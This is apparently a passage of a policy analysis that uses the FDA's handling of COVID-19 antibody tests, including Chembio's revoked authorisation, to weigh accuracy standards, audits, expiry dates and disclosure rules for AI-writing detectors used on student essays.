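The FDA authorised a very similar test, the ADVAITE RapCov, which has a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 95.2% according to the agency's *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance*. About 50% of its positive results are correct at 5% prevalence, 68% at 10% and 95% at 50%. The same kit could therefore be useful for testing people who had probably had COVID-19 and nearly worthless for screening an office where few had.

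Where prevalence is low, the FDA advises a second test, typically one that looks for antibodies to a different viral protein. If the second test is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, about 40.5 of the 45 true positives will test positive again, but only about 2.4 of the 47.5 false positives will. About 94% of people with two positive results would have antibodies. However, requiring two positive results identifies only 81% of people with antibodies, compared with 90% for one test.

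Using a different protein in the second test makes it less likely to repeat the first test's errors. If antibodies from an old cold react with the protein in the first test, a second test using the same protein may well give the same false positive. In its May template for rapid strip tests, the FDA told companies to recommend considering a second, different test after a positive result.

### Chembio's authorisation and its revocation

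Chembio's rapid test was one of the first antibody tests to win emergency authorisation, on 14 April. It used a drop of blood from a finger and gave a result in 15 minutes. CLN Stat (2020) reported a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 96% to 97%. A member of the company's board called this "extremely good performance" for a test of this kind.

Three later evaluations, two of them by independent bodies, found lower accuracy than Chembio had stated in its application and on its label. Data the company sent on 29 April and 15 May didn't resolve the FDA's concerns. On 22 May the agency told Chembio by email that the NCI results suggested a risk to patients, and gave the company three days to show that it could deal with the problem.

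Chembio replied on 24 May. The test uses an electronic reader, which reports a sample as positive if its signal reaches a cut-off. Chembio had raised the cut-off on one of its two readers from 25 to 35 and recalculated the NCI results. The table compares the figures. A sample counts as positive if it tests positive for either of the two antibody types the test looks for. The last column is calculated using Bayes' rule.

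| Source of the figures | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct positives at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in April | 95% | 3–4% | 56–63% |
| NCI, cut-off of 25 | 82.1% | 18.8% | 19% |
| Chembio's recalculation, cut-off of 35 | 82.1% | 6.5% | 40% |
| FDA minimum from May | 90% | 5% | 49% |

The new cut-off removed most of the false positives, but the test still failed both minimums. Chembio had also chosen the cut-off after seeing these samples' results, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it will be on new samples. The FDA had authorised the test only with the original cut-off, so the company couldn't sell the changed version without permission.

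The FDA revoked the authorisation on 16 June, nine weeks after granting it. It was the first such revocation for a COVID-19 antibody test, according to *FDA yanks EUA for serology test* (Fulton, 2020). The same day, the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* told the public that the test produced more false results than its label stated and could no longer be distributed. The announcement gave no error rates and no advice to people who had already taken the test. The revocation letter did include the NCI figures, and the FDA reprinted it in July in *Revocation of Authorization of Emergency Use of an In Vitro Diagnostic Device* (2020).

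By 1 February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 antibody tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on import alert, which lets officials stop shipments at the border. It removed tests when it refused authorisation, but also when a company missed the deadline or voluntarily withdrew its product, so not all 225 were proven failures.

Taking a test off a list leaves the kits in laboratories. The CDC's *Lab Alert* (2020) passed on an FDA letter that told laboratories and healthcare providers to stop using the removed tests. The letter also advised them what to do with leftover kits and how to decide whether to retest patients. Even so, West and colleagues report that poor tests remained in use after the rules tightened.

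### Speed and review

Shuren and Stenzel concluded that the FDA should not have allowed antibody tests onto the market without authorisation, "even within the limits we initially imposed". Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reproduces their other recommendations. They wanted the government to have the ability to evaluate tests independently in place before an outbreak, and to plan research into the disease's spread and immunity to it when an outbreak starts. They also called for better education about what the tests were for, and faster sharing of information.

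The Chembio case offers stronger support for independent evaluation than for authorisation alone. The FDA had reviewed Chembio's test, but it relied on the company's own data. It learned of the problem from further studies, two of them independent.

The best defence of the March policy is that it followed a delay in virus testing. The CDC had problems rolling out its own test, and the FDA's authorisation rules held up the alternatives. *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* says the rules slowed tests laboratories had developed for their own use, which are usually the first available in an emergency. In an essay cited in FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19*, the legal scholars Barbara Evans and Ellen Wright Clayton called the delay "deadly". The FDA relaxed the rules on 29 February and wrote its antibody policy barely two weeks later, when the harm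 from holding back tests was plain.

Delaying an antibody test does less harm than delaying a virus test, because someone who can't get a virus test may infect others without knowing it. Antibody tests had no established role in treating patients, and early on they were mainly useful for research. The FDA could have supported that research by allowing unreviewed tests only for researchers.

Researchers also needed accurate error rates, which the March policy didn't ensure. In a town where 5% of people had antibodies, a test that performed as Chembio's did at NCI would have come back positive for about 22% of residents. Researchers can correct for known error rates, but correcting with the rates reported in April would still have given an estimate of about 20%, four times the true share.

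Selling before review seems to have gone better with virus tests. Shuren and Stenzel say that companies sold very few of them before review, generally sold their own products and made far fewer false claims. Even so, Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) reports that nearly two-thirds of a sample of laboratories' applications had problems with the test's design or validation, which the FDA could find because the laboratories had to apply. The comparison with antibody tests favours a short deadline and published data over open-ended sale, though virus tests also attracted fewer resellers, which may explain some of the difference.

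Faster independent evaluation would reduce the conflict between releasing tests quickly and reviewing them first. NCI tested one antibody kit on 21 April, five weeks after the March policy began, and had sent the FDA data on 13 kits by 4 May. It could probably have started sooner if a laboratory and a protocol had already been in place. Some delay is unavoidable with a new disease, because evaluators cannot stockpile blood from recovered patients before the outbreak.

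## Applying medical-test rules to AI detectors

Like a doctor who orders an antibody test, an instructor who checks an essay for AI writing gets a result that is sometimes wrong. But doctors can usually find out later who was infected, while the writer may be the only person who knows how an essay was written. Patients also seldom try to fool the test, whereas some writers disguise AI text. And each new language model changes what the detector has to find. These differences make nearly every medical-test rule harder to apply to AI detectors.

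### Stating a use

The FDA reviews a medical test for one stated use. An AI detector's stated use might be to estimate whether a language model wrote an English essay of at least 300 words submitted by a university student, so that an instructor can decide whether to ask for drafts. The vendor would then need evidence about that kind of text, those writers and that decision. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the AI industry, concluded that FDA-style review fits best when a product has a specific application, because regulators can then most easily check its safety and effectiveness.

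*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a US agency that would approve certain complex algorithms for an intended use and could punish anyone who used them for something else. For example, it might approve a self-driving algorithm only for highways. Such a limit is harder to enforce on an AI detector offered as a web page with a text box. A vendor can refuse short texts, as Turnitin does, but it can't tell whether a pasted text is a student's essay or a job application, or what the user will do with the score.

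The statement also has to define what the detector is meant to detect. Garland points out that when a student brainstorms with a chatbot and then writes alone, the work falls between human and AI authorship. One course may allow this and another forbid it, so a single definition of "AI-written" can't match both courses' rules.

### Testing without a reference standard

Researchers usually work around the lack of a reference standard by testing detectors on human writing from before ChatGPT and AI text they generate themselves. The labels are reliable, but the human samples are years old, and the AI samples come from researchers' prompts rather than from students trying to escape detection. Supervised exams are a better source of recent human writing. Hao notes that they have fixed questions and supply authentic responses in large numbers, which makes error rates easier to measure. However,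 essays written under a time limit may differ from term papers.

The closest equivalent to the National Cancer Institute's evaluation of antibody tests is a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. In its pilot, some teams built generators to write news summaries that would pass as human-written, and others built detectors to catch them. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, report that some generators deceived most detectors, while some detectors caught nearly every generator. The detectors improved over three rounds, but only 6 of the 11 original detector teams took part in all three, so part of the improvement may reflect which teams stayed. The second round included only 100 human summaries, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have had a false positive rate of about 3%. The pilot also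 left out text written jointly by people and AI.

For its 2026 challenge, NIST (2026) planned to run the detectors on its own servers, using test items that participants never see, so that vendors can't train on the answers. NIST will publish results with team names, but participants may not advertise their standing or claim NIST's endorsement, so a vendor can't present a good result as certification. The plan scheduled the main phases for July to October, but the NIST website later gave October as the launch date.

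### How accurate is accurate enough

In May 2020 the FDA set a minimum for antibody tests of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A minimum for detectors would have to depend on what happens after a flag. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a measure for medical tests, called net benefit, that takes such consequences into account. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

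net benefit = *b* × *d* − (1 − *b*) × *f* × *w*

The first term is the number of true positives per item checked. The second is the number of false positives per item checked, multiplied by the weight *w* the user gives each one. Accusing nobody scores zero, so an institution would do better to ignore a detector with a negative score.

The weight *w* depends on how sure the user must be before acting. If the user acts once the probability reaches *p*, then *w* = *p* / (1 − *p*). *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who orders a biopsy once the chance of an aggressive cancer exceeds 10%. This doctor treats missing a cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so *w* is 1/9. A misconduct panel would probably reverse the ratio. If it punishes students only when it is at least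 90% sure, it treats a false accusation as nine times worse than a missed case, so *w* is 9.

Suppose AI wrote 20% of the essays, and every flag leads to an accusation. OpenAI's 2023 classifier, with its 26% detection rate and 9% false positive rate, scores

0.20 × 0.26 − 0.80 × 0.09 × 9 = 0.052 − 0.648 ≈ −0.60

A watermark detector that catches 95% of marked text with 1% false positives, roughly textGrain's performance on unedited passages of 400 tokens, scores

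0.20 × 0.95 − 0.80 × 0.01 × 9 = 0.190 − 0.072 ≈ +0.12

if all the AI essays carry the mark. That is as good as catching 12 AI essays in every 100 submitted, with no false accusations. If students change a quarter of the words, detection falls to 17% and the score to 0.034 − 0.072, or about −0.04.

These signs hold only for a weight of nine. The table also includes a weight of one half, for an instructor who uses a flag only to start a neutral conversation, and a weight of 99, for a panel that must be 99% sure before it expels someone.

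| Detector | Conversation (*w* = 0.5) | Penalty (*w* = 9) | Expulsion (*w* = 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | +0.02 | −0.60 | −7.08 |
| Watermark, unedited text | +0.19 | +0.12 | −0.60 |
| Watermark, a quarter of words changed | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.76 |

Net benefit is positive exactly when the positive predictive value exceeds the probability the user requires, so it also depends on the base rate. With a weight of nine on false positives, even the detector for unedited watermarked text does more harm than good if fewer than about 9% of the essays are watermarked. A detector that just met the FDA's minimum for antibody tests would have a net benefit of −0.18 at the 20% base rate.

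Pangram does much better on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. With a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.15%, the upper limit from Jabarian and Imas's test, it scores about +0.19. But in Saha and colleagues' harder test, it labelled 3.1% of AI-polished peer reviews as "AI". If every honest student had polished their essay with AI, as the rules allowed, and Pangram wrongly flagged those essays at the same rate, its score would be about −0.03.

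If instructors who don't use a detector wrongly suspect at least 4% of human texts, as in the research that Washington State University cited, their accusations would score no higher than −0.09, even if they caught every AI essay.

Students and deans may disagree about the weight, which neither the formula nor the test data can supply, so Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing tests across a range of reasonable preferences. They also warn that AUC can't replace this comparison. Dividing every predicted probability by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would then hear that it was 4%. Similarly, Iyer and colleagues point out that a detector with a nearly perfect AUC can still wrongly flag many human texts if users treat its scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.5. A university therefore needs the error rates at the threshold it will use.

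### Groups and second tests

A detector's false positive rate can be much higher for some writers than its average rate. *Who Writes What* (2025) compared detectors on matched samples of writing from different academic fields. The performance of at least five detectors differed significantly between humanities texts and science and technology texts.

The main obstacle to Garland's proposed audit by student group and type of assignment is the number of essays it requires. Showing that a false positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 human-written essays with no false flags. Doing this for every combination of ten student groups and four types of assignment would take about 12,000 essays, all confirmed to be human-written. A vendor or a consortium could collect them more easily than a single university.

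Garland would also set a separate threshold for each group and assignment. This would protect second-language writers from excess false flags, but the detector would miss more of the AI essays they submit. The university would have to decide who counts as a second-language writer, and students would have a reason to claim that they do.

A second AI-text classifier is a poor equivalent of the FDA's second antibody test, because a style that misleads one classifier may mislead the other. Records of the writing process are less affected by style. Hao explains that people typically pause, type in bursts, go back and revise, while pasted or retyped text shows little of this. But a student who knows about the check could try to fake these patterns.

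Hao describes another follow-up test for exams with a few fixed questions. The examiner generates about 200 AI essays per question and looks for substantial overlap with the student's answer. This can catch some essays that mix human and AI writing, but it doesn't work if students choose their own topics.

Even a weak detector could be useful with a good second test. Suppose a panel accuses only students whom OpenAI's classifier flags and who also fail an independent check that catches 80% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 5% of human-written work. The net benefit at a weight of nine rises from −0.60 to about +0.01. This calculation leaves out the harm to students who are cleared by the second check but may still spend weeks under investigation.

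### Incidents, withdrawals and expiry dates

Companies and hospitals have to report suspected failures of medical tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, proposes similar duties for foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models). Developers would have to disclose incidents, including near misses, and give users an easy way to complain. An ombudsman could record harms.

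With detectors, it is often unclear whether an incident has occurred, because a panel may clear a student only for lack of proof. Universities could instead report facts that don't depend on who wrote the essay: the detector's version, its score, the other evidence and the outcome of the case. These records would show how often panels upheld referrals, and for which groups of students. They would contain few of the AI essays the detector missed, because nobody investigates those.

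If a detector were withdrawn, the people it had flagged would have to be told. The maker of a hosted detector can email its account holders, but it doesn't know which students they accused, so universities would have to search their own files and reopen cases that had relied on the tool. For tools that people download, the Ada Lovelace Institute would require hosting sites such as Hugging Face to restrict, suspend or retire harmful models, but that would not affect copies people already have.

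The case for an expiry date is that detection rates can fall sharply when a new model appears, as Nakajima and Mizuno found with GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) reports the same weakness in many other detectors. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested 15 language models as detectors on text from 15 models. Accuracy averaged 76.5%, but it varied so much between pairs (a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points) that the average is a poor guide to any one pair. The newest generation of detectors usually scored highest, particularly on text from the two older generations.

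A practical label would list the AI models tested, mark major new ones as untested and lapse on a fixed date, because a label that lapsed whenever any company released a model would almost never be valid. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* calls for the repeated testing that such a label would need. Testing on new AI text measures only the detection rate, so vendors would also need new human writing to measure false positives, since people's style may change too.

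### Review before release, or disclosure

Tutt's proposed agency could set standards, require disclosure or require approval before sale. One sample standard says that software that screens job applicants must not underrepresent any protected class by more than 20% in the group it favours. A limit on the gap between groups' false positive rates would be a natural equivalent for detectors. Tutt also suggests varying the scrutiny with an algorithm's complexity, which suits detectors less well because a simple detector that leads to expulsions can do more harm than a complex one used to estimate how much of the web is AI-written.

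The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to prove to a regulator that a foundation model is safe before selling it, with outside audits as part of the process. It concedes that medical-device review mostly examines products in narrow contexts. That is a weakness for a general-purpose model but much less of one for a detector, which does one job. The institute's concern about the cost of compliance also applies to detectors, since Turnitin could probably afford a formal review but students who publish a free detector could not.

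Requiring approval can also give companies a reason to produce evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies an incentive to find out. Workado fits this pattern because it sold its detector without testing it on the kind of writing its customers submitted. But AI Now's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" and of regulators serving the industry they oversee. Chembio's antibody test shows that approval based on a company's own data can give users false confidence.

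*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises the constitutional objection that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like prior restraint. It favours voluntary testing and standards. A ban on unreviewed detectors might face a similar challenge, because a detector's score is a statement about a text. A requirement to publish error rates would probably be easier to defend.

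The US government has so far focused its reviews on the most capable AI models. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give it up to 30 days to assess these models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The resulting framework, still unpublished in October, is voluntary, though Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

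Disclosure takes less work than review. Tutt's middle option would have companies describe how well an algorithm works and which errors it is most likely to make, without revealing trade secrets. A model card can hold this information, and STARD-AI, a 2025 reporting guideline for studies of AI diagnostic tests, is a suitable checklist. Researchers using it to study a detector would have to explain where their samples came from and how they knew who had written each one. But OpenAI prominently disclosed its classifier's error rates in 2023 and later said that people had still relied on it for consequential decisions.

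### Whether to release a weak tool openly

One argument for open release is that outsiders find errors the maker missed or didn't publish. Much of the best evidence about Pangram, GPTZero and Perspective came from researchers who could run the tools themselves. OpenAI restricts textGrain, and the main accuracy figures for it still come from the company. But outsiders could test a detector before its general release if makers gave evaluators and civil society groups the "structured access" that the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends. The maker shouldn't be able to choose only friendly testers or veto what they publish.

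OpenAI said in 2023 that it was releasing its classifier to get feedback. Teachers can say whether a tool is convenient or confusing, but they usually can't tell whether a particular flag was right. A trial on essays written under supervision would reveal more about the classifier's errors and put no student at risk.

Supporters of release can also argue that teachers will buy a worse detector if a careful lab withholds its own, which assumes that the lab's is better. If Workado's detector caught 53.2% of AI text with about 4% false positives, as the FTC's figures imply, it would score about −0.20, compared with −0.60 for OpenAI's classifier at the same base rate and weight. The comparison is rough because the tests used different texts, but it gives no reason to think that OpenAI's tool would have spared students false accusations. Its availability also did not keep Turnitin's detector out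 of universities. The argument would be stronger for a free tool that was clearly more accurate than those on sale.

The usual reply is that a leading lab's name makes people trust a weak tool too much. There is some evidence for this. The Maryland school technology specialist expected OpenAI's classifier to help unblock ChatGPT, and the Australian professor lost hope in other detectors when OpenAI withdrew its own. Both treated OpenAI's product as a guide to what detection in general could do.

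These remarks from two people don't show how much the name mattered. Universities also relied on scores from Turnitin, which is not a leading AI lab, and people may trust any precise percentage that appears in official software. Researchers could separate these effects by showing instructors the same essay and score under OpenAI's name, an unknown vendor's name or no name, then asking what they would do next. If the name made instructors more willing to accuse students, a lab would need stronger evidence than a small vendor before releasing the same tool, because its false positives would lead to more accusations.
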